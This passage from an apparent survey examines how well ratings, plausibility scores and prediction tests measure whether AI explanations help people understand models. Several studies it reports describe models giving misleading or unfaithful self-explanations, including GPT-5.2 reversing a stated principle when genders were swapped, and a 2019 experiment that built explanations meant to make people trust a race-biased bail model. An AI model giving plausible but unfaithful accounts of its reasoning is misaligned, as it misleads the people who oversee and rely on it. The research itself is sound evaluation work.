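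Participants may also want to please the researcher, and someone who has just tried the researcher's new explanation tool can easily guess which answer would do so. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, cite evidence that people overestimate their knowledge more on topics that it is socially desirable to know about, although Rozenblit and Keil took the opposite view. High expectations of an AI system can also be enough to change how participants perceive it, as the experiments in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) found.

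The same pressures can lower a second rating. Meyers and colleagues point out that people who have to answer the same question twice may take this as a hint that they exaggerated the first time. In their first experiment, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, tried to explain one, and then rated all six again. Their ratings fell for the unexplained devices as well as the explained one. Two more experiments, which included a control group that explained nothing, also found that explaining one thing lowered people's ratings for others. Some of the drop in ratings after an explanation is therefore a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of gaps in understanding, so comparing ratings with performance is more informative.

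### The illusion with AI explanations

Chromik and colleagues adapted the procedure to an AI model. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with the model's estimate of the borrower's risk of missing a payment. The model combined the votes of 100 decision trees, which used seven facts about each borrower. SHAP, one of the methods the fraud analysts tried, coloured each fact red if it raised the estimate and blue if it lowered it. Forty people took part with a moderator on a video call, and 107 crowdworkers did so alone.

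The crowdworkers first studied a table without explanations and rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7 on average. The average rose to 4.75 when they saw the SHAP colours. They then wrote 50 to 100 words about how the model worked, answered eight test questions about its predictions, and saw how many they had got right, rating their understanding again after each step. Writing the description and taking the test barely changed their ratings. Seeing their results lowered the average to 3.64, below their initial rating without explanations.

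The crowdworkers got 2.66 questions right on average, where guessing would give 1.86. The people with a moderator did slightly better, at 2.85. They also lowered their ratings earlier, from 4.60 to 3.95, when they had to write down how the model worked. They spent about eleven minutes on the writing, compared with under seven for the crowdworkers, so they may have tried harder. Asking people to explain how something works, a common suggestion for correcting overconfidence, apparently does little for people hurrying through an online study.

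Crowdworkers tended to lower their ratings even if they got five of the eight questions right, which suggests that they had expected to do better. But some of the drop may come from how the rating scale was defined. Chromik and colleagues had told participants that a 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features. Most of the test questions asked for the predicted risk to within a range of 20 percentage points, which requires knowing more than that. A participant could honestly choose 4, fail the test, and then lower the rating after learning what the researchers meant by understanding. Everyone also had the explanations before the test, so the experiment can't show how people would have scored or rated themselves without explanations.

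### Heatmaps in the wrong place

Baer and colleagues varied the quality of the explanations and measured ratings and performance. Their 200 participants learned to predict how an AI would sort artificial curves into two classes. Each curve was a random wiggle with an added peak (class A) or valley (class B) that took up 15% of its length. The wiggle had its own peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the added one was hard to find without help. A heatmap showed where to look but not which class the curve belonged to. The researchers simulated the AI, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation was.

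They randomly assigned each person to one of four levels of correctness. At 100%, the highlighted region covered the added peak or valley. For the other levels, they slid the region sideways until 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped. Participants practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each prediction, then made predictions for another 20 without feedback.

Mean accuracy on the last 20 curves was 69.0% with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% at 85% correctness, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, and reducing correctness from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. With fully correct heatmaps, some participants did very well and others stayed near chance, while at 70% and 55% correctness nobody scored above 75%.

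People's ratings of their own understanding fell much less than their scores. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. That share was 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%. Between the best and worst heatmaps, the average score above chance fell by almost nine tenths, from 19 points to 2.5, while the share of people who claimed to understand fell by just over a third. This is surprising because participants were shown the AI's answer after every practice trial, so those with the worst heatmaps had seen that they got about half of those trials wrong.

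Participants rated five statements about matters such as whether the explanation was helpful, detailed and complete. Averaged over the four conditions, these ratings correlated at .65 to .83 with one another but at most .24 with accuracy. Participants seem to have had a general attitude towards the explanations that influenced all five ratings. If so, high scores for helpfulness, completeness and understanding are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

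The correlations between ratings and accuracy ranged from .28 to .43 in the group with fully correct heatmaps, but most were near zero in the other groups. For the 55% group, this is weak evidence against ratings, because luck accounts for roughly four fifths of the variation in that group's scores. If nearly everyone is guessing on 20 curves, some will score 40% and others 60% by chance. The 85% group is a better test because luck accounts for only about a third of the variation there, and most of its correlations were still near zero. However, with about 50 people in each group, a correlation has a margin of error of nearly .3 in either direction, so the contrast between the groups is tentative.

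Baer and colleagues had planned only the comparisons of accuracy between levels of correctness. They label everything else exploratory, including the ratings, the correlations and the verbal descriptions below. They also note that nobody has properly validated the widely used questionnaire from which they took the five statements.

### Predicting well without stating the rule

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps, 23 had predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, a score that guessing would produce less than 1% of the time. Only 12 of those 23 named the peaks and valleys, while nine named something else and two didn't name a pattern.

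These results make a high forward-simulation score harder to interpret. The eleven people who predicted well without naming the rule may have known it but struggled to put it into words, which is plausible with abstract curves. They may instead have learned to use the heatmap, for example by associating certain highlighted shapes with class A, without accurately understanding how the AI decided. Baer and colleagues say that a single open-ended question can't distinguish these possibilities. A researcher could test them with new curves for which a rough rule and the true rule give different answers, such as one where the highlighted stretch rises steadily but has no peak.

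Other participants named the rule but predicted poorly. In the group whose heatmaps were 85% correct, 17 people named the rule, compared with 14 in the group with fully correct heatmaps, but nine of the 17 scored below 80%. Some of their brief answers may have sounded better informed than they were. Some participants may also have known the rule but applied it to the wrong part of the curve because the heatmap was slightly off. A forward-simulation score therefore depends on both what a person knows about the model and how well they can use a particular explanation. It is still better evidence of understanding than a rating, since 12 of the 14 people who named the rule with fully correct heatmaps also predicted well.

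### Explanations with nothing in them

Placebo explanations, which carry no information, go back to a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues. The researchers concluded that people notice when they are given no reason but may be satisfied with an empty one.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used chess to compare placebo explanations with useful ones. Crowdworkers practised on up to ten puzzles, and an AI agent showed them the best move when they chose a wrong one. One group got only the move. A second also got a placebo, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which they already knew because the agent always recommended the best move. A third got a useful explanation instead of the placebo, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then did up to five test puzzles without help.

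The groups' survey ratings did not differ significantly on satisfaction with the practice, satisfaction with the agent or the perceived power of its explanations. If anything, people rated the useful explanations slightly lower for explanatory power. But people who had received useful explanations did significantly better on the test than people who had received placebos. They scored an average of 0.129, against 0.102, on a measure that rewarded solving puzzles quickly and in few moves.

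Shymanski and colleagues go too far in treating the lack of a significant difference as support for their hypothesis that placebo explanations are just as satisfying as useful ones. Only about 30 people in each group answered the survey, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Three of their other predictions failed: useful explanations were not rated higher than placebos for explanatory power, placebos were not significantly more satisfying than no explanation, and people with useful explanations did not score significantly better than people with none (0.110). The researchers suspect the explanations annoyed people, since most of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. The performance result is also not very secure, because they discarded 44% of test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes.

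In their stronger follow-up, *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people choose the best ages for hypothetical Americans to claim their state pensions. One group received useful explanations, another received placebos, and a third received no explanation. Participants again rated placebos and useful explanations as equally satisfying. In the test, the group given useful explanations made smaller errors than the placebo group and earned larger bonuses than both other groups. The placebo group did no better than the group given no explanation.

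The useful explanations in both studies taught people a task rather than how a model worked, so these results are only indirect evidence about whether people can judge their understanding of a model. The fraud analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, felt more confident with real explanations than with placebos but made no better decisions. Ratings can apparently understate or overstate how much an explanation helps.

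Some researchers now run such tests with language models in place of people. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two models judge forecasts of household electricity use. They report that explanatory text raised the models' confidence regardless of what it said. This doesn't show that people would react the same way.

### Confidence and accuracy in Ms. Pac-Man

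Researchers can also ask participants how confident they are in each answer, then compare confidence with accuracy question by question. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, with 100 participants and four AI agents that play the video game Ms. Pac-Man. They trained each agent by rewarding a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of an agent's behaviour and had to pick that agent's goal from the four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

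Each participant tried four kinds of explanation, with four questions on each. One was a video of the agent in a similar situation during training. Another showed, in words and a chart, the rewards the agent expected over its next 40 steps. The other two explained only the next action, one with a sentence describing it and the other with a heatmap of what influenced it.

| Explanation | Correct goals | Correct when confident | Correct when unconfident | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
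|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53% | 57% | 38% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 35% | 37% | 35% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 29% | 28% | 33% | 3.50 |
| Heatmap | 23% | 24% | 18% | 3.23 |

The two columns on confidence combine "confident" with "very confident" and "unconfident" with "very unconfident". Confidence was clearly linked to accuracy only for the video. With the sentence about the next action, participants were confident or very confident in 55% of their answers, and 28% of those answers were right. Towers and colleagues say that accuracy with this explanation fell as confidence rose, but the numbers are too small to show more than the absence of a link.

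The ratings of understanding would have misled anyone choosing between these explanations. Participants felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, though they were far less accurate with the sentence. They gave the reward forecast the lowest rating, but it had the second-highest accuracy. (This accuracy came mostly from one goal, since only the agent that tried to lose a life had forecasts of negative rewards.) The sentence was a short, easily read description of the next action, and participants may have rated how well they understood it rather than how well they understood the agent's goal.

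Towers and colleagues admit that some participants found the instructions or explanations confusing, and that they included no attention checks after the opening questions. Careless answers would weaken any link between confidence and accuracy. But they can't fully explain the result, because the same participants' confidence was linked to their accuracy when they had the video.

### Trust in a biased model

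Trust is a judgement about the model, so people can report their trust accurately and still be wrong to trust it. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tried to make people trust a model that they would reject if they knew how it worked. They recruited law students somewhat familiar with bail decisions and asked which facts about a defendant a model should or shouldn't use. The students most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates and to leave out race and gender, so the researchers built a model that did the reverse.

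Next they wrote three explanations of this model as lists of if-then rules. Each list gave the same answer as the model in at least 97% of test cases, but its rules could use different facts from the model's, because facts correlated with race or gender can stand in for them. Forty-one students each saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the real rules, 9.1% said yes. The share was 10% for an explanation that mentioned race and gender, 70% for one that left them out, and 88% for one that left them out and included jail terms and missed court dates.

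With about ten students per version, these percentages are rough, but the gap is far too big to be due to chance. The students' comments confirm that they mainly checked whether race and gender appeared, which was sensible. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations, but the students had no way to find out that the real model used race. A high trust rating therefore can't show that an explanation is good, because a misleading explanation can raise trust more than an honest one.

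Six other students could question the model through an interactive tool, for example about how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. The group is tiny, but the result suggests that people judge a model better when they can choose what to look at.

### What ratings can measure

Researchers who use ratings can reply that they want to know whether people will accept a tool and be willing to use it, since a good explanation doesn't help anyone if nobody uses the tool. In a review cited by Shymanski and colleagues, Lopes and colleagues call satisfaction a very direct measure because explanations are supposed to satisfy users, but they consider it more useful with experts than with lay people. Shymanski and colleagues think that placebos are suitable when people only want reassurance. For example, a patient may want to know that a drug treats their illness without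 hearing about the chemistry.

This is a fair defence of ratings as a measure of acceptance, but not as evidence that people understand a model. The bail experiment also shows why acceptance isn't always good. Ratings may not predict use very well. Lukassen and colleagues cite work by Spillner and colleagues (2026) in which people's stated trust didn't match how much they relied on a system. Stated preferences can also change with the task, as they did in Buçinca and colleagues' food experiments.

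Ratings did track performance in a few of these cases. Confidence tracked accuracy with the Ms. Pac-Man videos, which were also the only explanations that helped people with every goal. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, ratings tracked accuracy only with fully correct heatmaps, and mainly among people who scored at least 80%. If this pattern holds, ratings are more informative about people who already understand the model than about people who don't, even though the second group is the more important one to identify in a safety check.

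Showing people their results may make their ratings of their own understanding more accurate. Chromik and colleagues' crowdworkers kept their high ratings through the test and lowered them only when they saw their total score, such as two out of eight. Baer and colleagues told participants whether they were right after each practice trial, but do not mention giving them a total. Many participants with poor heatmaps still said they understood. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that seeing a total explains the different results. A researcher could test this by showing a random half of the participants their total before they rate their understanding.

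## Explanations that look right but do not help people predict the model

Researchers can also ask participants to judge the explanation rather than their own understanding of the model. Participants compare the explanation with the reasons they would have given for the answer, so it can score well even if the model reached that answer in another way.

Some researchers make the same comparison with a formula instead of raters. *The XAI alignment problem* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) describes how they take a region that people marked as important in an image and calculate how much the heatmap overlaps it. One common measure, intersection over union, divides the area that the two regions share by the total area they cover. Suppose the marked region is a dog that covers 30 squares of a grid, the heatmap covers 28, and they share 25. Together they cover 33 squares, so the score is 25/33, or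 0.76. A heatmap entirely outside the dog scores 0, even if it accurately shows what the model used.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper about language models that explain their own answers, attributes the high plausibility of these explanations partly to such methods. Most studies collect human ratings or measure similarity to a human explanation. The paper objects that several explanations of one answer can be valid.

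### A husky classifier that looks for snow

In this invented example, a classifier sorts photographs of dogs into "husky" and "other". Nearly all the huskies in its training photographs stood on snow, so it learned to output "husky" whenever it detects snow. Two groups of participants see a photograph of a husky on snow, which the classifier labelled correctly. One group gets a heatmap that highlights the dog, and rates the heatmap 6 out of 7 on average. The other group gets a heatmap that highlights the snow, and rates it 2 on average. Both groups then predict the classifier's label for four new photographs.

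| New photograph | Prediction after the dog heatmap | Prediction after the snow heatmap | Classifier's actual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky on snow | husky | husky | husky |
| Husky on a lawn | husky | other | other |
| Beagle on snow | other | husky | husky |
| Beagle on a lawn | other | other | other |

The group with the popular heatmap predicts the classifier's output correctly for two of the four photographs, no better than guessing, and is wrong on the two that the classifier mislabels. The group with the unpopular heatmap predicts all four correctly. A researcher who collected only ratings would choose the popular heatmap, even though it hides the classifier's fault.

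A prediction test can distinguish the two heatmaps only if it includes enough photographs that the classifier mislabels, and an ordinary collection may not contain enough of them.

### Five explanation methods and their ratings

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) ran a forward-simulation test on two small neural networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Right and wrong outputs of each kind appeared equally often, as in the husky table, so a participant who always gave the true answer would score 50%.

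They compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME, which the fraud analysts also used, lists the five features that mattered most, with weights.
- Anchor gives a rule under which the network's output will almost certainly stay the same.
- The prototype method shows a similar known case and the features that make it similar.
- The decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits that would flip the output.
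- The composite method combines the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the new cases again. The new cases never came with explanations, since those could have given away the answers. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input and the network's output, then predicted its output for an edited version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

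Of the 20 comparisons that Hase and Bansal report, only two showed a statistically significant change in how accurately people predicted the model. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points, and prototypes raised it in the counterfactual tests by almost 10. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 comparisons, so these two results are tentative. No participants repeated the test without explanations, so some of the change could also come from seeing the same questions twice.

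Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did". The composite explanations had the second-highest average rating on both tasks, but they did not significantly improve predictions on either, and they changed accuracy on the income records by only 0.3 points. Prototypes got the lowest rating on those records, although they were the only method with a clear gain in the counterfactual tests.

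Hase and Bansal then checked whether students who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict the edited version correctly. For film reviews, moving from a rating of 4 to a rating of 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. For income records, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. Both ranges include zero, so there may be no link, but they also include increases of about five points per step, which would add up to a useful link over a seven-point scale. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that they have not shown that ratings and accuracy are unrelated.

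One of their film reviews shows how a sensible explanation can fail. The network labeled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet", which is a believable reason for that label. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the network labeled it negative. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave students no way to predict the label without that word. Only 7 of 13 predictions were right after students had seen explanations.

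### Sensible explanations from language models

Language models explain their answers fluently, which can make a misleading explanation harder to notice. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when the researchers asked, it answered "no".

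Chen and colleagues turned this kind of check into a measure called simulation precision. Language models first write follow-up questions related to an explanation. Human annotators then work out which answer the explanation implies for each question, using common sense where it leaves a gap. If GPT-4 explains that eagles can fly because all birds can, for example, the annotators should infer "yes" for penguins. The researchers discard questions for which the explanation implies no answer, and put the rest to the model. With *C* for the set of remaining questions, *h*(*x*) for the answer that the annotator infers for question *x*, and *o*(*x*) for the model's actual answer:

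precision = (number of questions in *C* where *h*(*x*) = *o*(*x*)) / (number of questions in *C*)

If an explanation implies answers to six questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 83%. On yes-or-no questions that take several steps of factual reasoning, average precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. The measure does detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen.

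Chen and colleagues also had people rate each explanation's plausibility, meaning its factual correctness and logical coherence. For each question, they compared four explanations, two from each model. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.39, but plausibility correlated with precision at 0.01. They conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more precise.

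Noise may still explain the missing correlation, although they argue that it can't. The agreement between raters shows only that the plausibility ratings were not pure noise. Each explanation's precision is also noisy because it depends on a handful of questions, and the four explanations came from two models with similar average precision, so a moderate relationship could be hard to see. A relationship would probably appear if the comparison included very bad explanations, such as the forced ones, which argue for false answers. The result is better evidence that ratings can't be used to choose between decent explanations than that plausibility and precision are unrelated.

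For tasks with many acceptable outputs, such as writing a summary, an observer can't be expected to predict the model's exact words. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) therefore has the observer infer a set of possible outputs. Precision is how often the model's actual output falls within that set.

### Newer models, and AI stand-ins for people

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added a baseline without explanations, which simulation precision lacks. They tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two respects. A predictor saw the model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, with and without the model's explanation. With *A* for accuracy, their measure is the share of the possible improvement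 that explanations deliver:

gain = (*A*(with) − *A*(without)) / (1 − *A*(without))

The gain is the share of prediction errors that explanations remove, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% is a gain of 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Explanations helped for every model, with gains between 11% and 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors wrongly predicted the model's answer in the second case. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it swerved into the men.

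Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The substitutes produced about nine tenths of the gain. The researchers emphasise the remaining tenth, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack, but the nine tenths matter more for plausibility. A sensible justification from a model with no access to the first one's workings was nearly as useful, probably because different models often give the same answer for similar reasons. Such a justification would not help people predict a model that has an unusual reason for its answer, like the husky classifier.

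The predictors in that study were language models rather than people. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used both to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. After the 28 human participants saw GPT-4's explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. The paper's claim that explanations consistently improve accuracy for people is therefore too strong. When language models wrote the follow-up questions, explanations changed people's accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

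Participants' comments show how a persuasive explanation can mislead. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant assumed that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of people abandoning a correct first guess because of a detail irrelevant to the model's answer.

The AI predictors gained far more than the people, around 15 points for the stronger predictor and 30 for the weaker. Part of this difference may be artificial, because the AI predictors could apparently decline to guess, which would have lowered their scores before they saw an explanation. Still, one AI predictor matched the human participants' yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time. Results from AI predictors, including those of Mayne and colleagues, may therefore overstate how much people would gain.

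Two other studies give reasons for caution about AI stand-ins. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports evidence that they can rely on prior knowledge of the task instead of the explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), rewriting the most influential evidence as fluent prose barely helped an AI predictor, while a plain template that gave the most influential sentence helped much more. Fluency may affect human readers differently, so a test without people could miss the problem that makes plausible explanations risky.

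AI predictors can also fail to benefit from explanations that seem relevant. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviour from language models and tested which edits to the prompt changed it. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function that picks random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only one. An AI predictor then judged whether such an edit would change the behaviour, with or without tools that describe the model's internal activity, including sparse-autoencoder features.

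None of the three tools improved the predictions. Their outputs looked relevant because they almost always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour. But one tool's outputs contained an explicit statement that the first caused the second for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

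### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people may read this text as a record of how the model reached the answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences influenced later ones. The researchers used reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote about school-level maths problems. For each sentence they studied, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence counted as a cause. The models always chose their most likely next word, so random variation couldn't produce a change.

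Eighty participants with university degrees answered 50 questions. Each question showed a target sentence and four earlier sentences, only one of which was a cause of the target. Participants also saw how the target sentence would begin without that cause. They identified the cause 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. People who took longer on a question, had a technical background or had more experience of AI were no more accurate.

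Agreement between participants didn't make an answer reliable. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right on only 40% of them. Accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen-3. A score below chance suggests that people chose plausible wrong answers over the right one, although a few unusual questions could also produce it.

The test defines a cause narrowly, as a sentence whose deletion changes what the model writes. In one question, the problem was about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because the model started its next sentence differently without this remark. An earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres is a more obvious choice, but deleting it changed nothing, perhaps because the problem also gives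 the distance. The model may have used that sentence when it was present and taken the number from the problem when it was deleted.

Levy and colleagues show that people are bad at predicting how removing a sentence from a model's reasoning affects a later one. This is a good reason not to treat the reasoning text as a transparent record of the model's computation. But it doesn't show that people would miss which facts or arguments the final answer depended on, and someone monitoring the model may most want to know that.

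### Forty sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers still use plausibility ratings to check explanations of single units. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) presents an AI agent that writes three descriptions of a sparse-autoencoder feature. The first describes the text that activates the feature, the second describes the words that become more likely when the agent strengthens the activation, and the third explains how the two are connected. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. A language model scores the connection from 1 to 5, and a score of at least 4 passes.

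To check these scores, two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders rated the plausibility of the connections for 40 features, without seeing the system's scores or each other's ratings. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the system's scores. They agreed with the system's pass-or-fail decisions on 38 and 37 of the 40 features, and with each other on 37.

This is good evidence that the automated score can replace these two researchers in judging how plausible a connection looks. The correlations might be lower for randomly chosen features, because Liu and colleagues deliberately included low, middle and high scores, which are easier to tell apart. The agreement can't establish that the connections are correct, because the researchers and the language model could have the same idea of a sensible connection and make the same mistakes. Nobody tested whether a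 description helps people predict what a feature will do.

Liu and colleagues claim only that the score agrees with human judgements of plausibility. Only the description of the connection depends entirely on judgement, because they check the other two descriptions against the feature itself. For the first, a language model writes passages that should activate the feature and similar ones that should not, and the system measures the activations. For the second, the system compares the description with the words that became more or less likely.

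Requiring a sensible connection between what a feature responds to and what it promotes favours features that make sense to people. One feature responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". Both descriptions passed their tests, but Liu and colleagues found no supported connection between them. If the feature really does link the two, an accurate account of it would still fail the test for a sensible connection.

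A prediction test would avoid this problem because an odd but accurate explanation would score well. Participants could read the agent's explanation of a feature, then choose which of two words becomes more likely in a new passage when researchers strengthen that feature. A control group would make the same choice after reading the explanation of a different feature.

### Whether explanations should be plausible at all

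Jin and colleagues argue that researchers should not use plausibility as a goal when designing or evaluating explanations. People who judge an explanation usually assume that it is faithful to the model. If the explanation is unfaithful, making it more plausible only makes it more persuasive. If it is faithful, researchers can make it more plausible and keep it faithful only by making the model reason more like people do. That may reduce the model's accuracy and doesn't make it more transparent.

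Their other argument is about trust. People expect a good explanation to go with a good decision, as it often does when another person explains something. If a model's explanations are equally plausible whether it is right or wrong, people can't use them to catch its mistakes. They may trust the model too much, or lose trust in it altogether once they notice a convincing explanation for an obvious error.

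The case for plausibility is that people won't use an explanation that makes no sense to them. Jin and colleagues' own work with neurosurgeons supports this. The surgeons assessed heatmaps from an AI that graded brain tumours, and they preferred those that missed part of the relevant region to those that included irrelevant areas. They didn't want the confusion of working out why the AI had highlighted something that meant nothing to them.

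Jin and colleagues reply that the problem is the form of the explanation, not its content. A heatmap shows which regions of an image influenced the model's output, but the doctor has to work out which features in those regions mattered and why. This is easy when the highlighted region is familiar and very hard when it isn't. They recommend explanations that also describe the highlighted features, so that people can follow the model's reasoning even when it differs from their own. For the husky classifier, a caption such as "snow in the background raises the score for husky" would make the unpopular heatmap easy to understand without changing it to highlight the dog.

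This reply works when someone knows what the model found. If an AI has discovered a pattern in healthy tissue that no doctor has a name for, perhaps nobody can write the caption. Jin and colleagues accept plausibility as an intermediate measure, for example to estimate how people will react to explanations of right and wrong decisions. They want explanations of poor decisions to look less plausible.

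Even this standard is hard to meet when a model is often right for bad reasons. A faithful heatmap of the husky classifier highlights the snow whether the dog is a husky or a beagle. People can learn from it to distrust the classifier, but they can't tell which labels are wrong and may reject correct ones. Researchers who use ratings could ask participants separately whether they can follow the explanation and whether it describes a good reason for the label. A low rating on the second question would then count against the classifier rather than the heatmap.

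## Correct answers that come from prior knowledge or leaked answers

People can score well on a prediction test without learning anything about the model. Someone who predicts the label "dog" may only have recognised the beagle in the photograph, or copied the label from an explanation that reads "the ears are typical of a dog".

### Predicting a unit without an explanation

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, measured how well people can predict a unit's activation without an explanation of the unit. Participants chose between two copies of a photograph that activated the unit strongly, each partly covered by a square. The researchers had tried the square in every position and used the two that lowered the activation most and least. Other researchers used the same task in 2023.

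The units came from nine layers of InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs. In all, 323 crowdworkers took part, and the main results come from the 250 who passed every quality check. Each of them saw only one of five kinds of reference images:

- nine photographs that activated the unit strongly
- nine synthetic feature visualizations
- five photographs and four synthetic images
- strongly activating photographs, blurred except for the most important patch
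- no reference images at all

People were right 60% of the time without reference images and between 66% and 68% of the time with them, whichever kind they saw. An accuracy of 67% is 17 points above chance, but people reached 10 of those points without any explanation. The reference images added the other seven, give or take about five.

Some simple rules that ignore the unit do just as well as the people without references. Three of the researchers went through the trials and picked the copy in which the square hid less of the main object, in effect guessing at random on the third of trials with no clear answer. This rule was right 63% of the time. Picking the copy whose square covered the plainer part of the photograph, such as blue sky, was equally accurate. Keeping the centre of the photograph visible worked less well. These rules probably beat chance because a network trained to name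 objects has many units that respond to parts of objects. A participant could use one of these rules for every unit and score only three to five percentage points lower than the people who had references.

The comparison between the groups is imperfect in two ways. The covered photograph strongly activated the unit, so even people without references saw an example of what it responds to, and their 60% may reflect a little real information about the unit. Also, only people with references had to repeat their practice trials, with feedback, until they got them all right, because the other group's practice trials had no obvious right answer. Some of the seven points may come from this better practice.

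Carelessness probably doesn't explain the small benefit, since two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored only one to six points higher than the crowdworkers. The task may be hard because a square of fixed size can't always cover exactly what a unit responds to. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. How well people do without references also depends on the task. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, where the two query images were different photographs, people without references scored close to chance.

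### What a correction for guessing leaves in

The standard correction for guessing turns an accuracy *p* in a two-choice test back into *k*, the fraction of answers that people know:

*k* = 2*p* − 1

Correcting for lucky guesses turns an accuracy of 67% into 34% and an accuracy of 60% into 20%. The correction does not remove prior knowledge, so the control group, who saw no explanation, still appear to know 20% of the answers. A researcher also has to subtract the control group's score to find what the explanation added. The reference images raised the share of known answers from 20% to 34%, which is 14 of the 80 points left to gain, or 17.5%. The uncorrected accuracies give the same result, because (67 − 60)/(100 − 60) is also 17.5%. Mayne and colleagues used this measure for their AI predictors.

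The correction is valid only if people either know the answer or choose at random. Someone who has a weak hunch on every trial and is right 67% of the time would also get a *k* of 34%, without knowing any answer for certain. The formula also fails when people have a wrong idea about a unit. For one of Zimmermann and colleagues' units, accuracy was clearly below 50%, which makes *k* negative.

Researchers can instead let participants admit that they don't know. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test in which people identify distorted images by choosing one of ten labels or pressing a button marked "Cannot tell". The button is meant to separate recognition from lucky guesses when the distortion has destroyed most of the image. It would also remove some guesses from the test with covered photographs, but someone who always picks the copy with the dog's face showing would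 feel no need to press it, so researchers still need a group without explanations to measure that habit.

### Ruling out the wrong image

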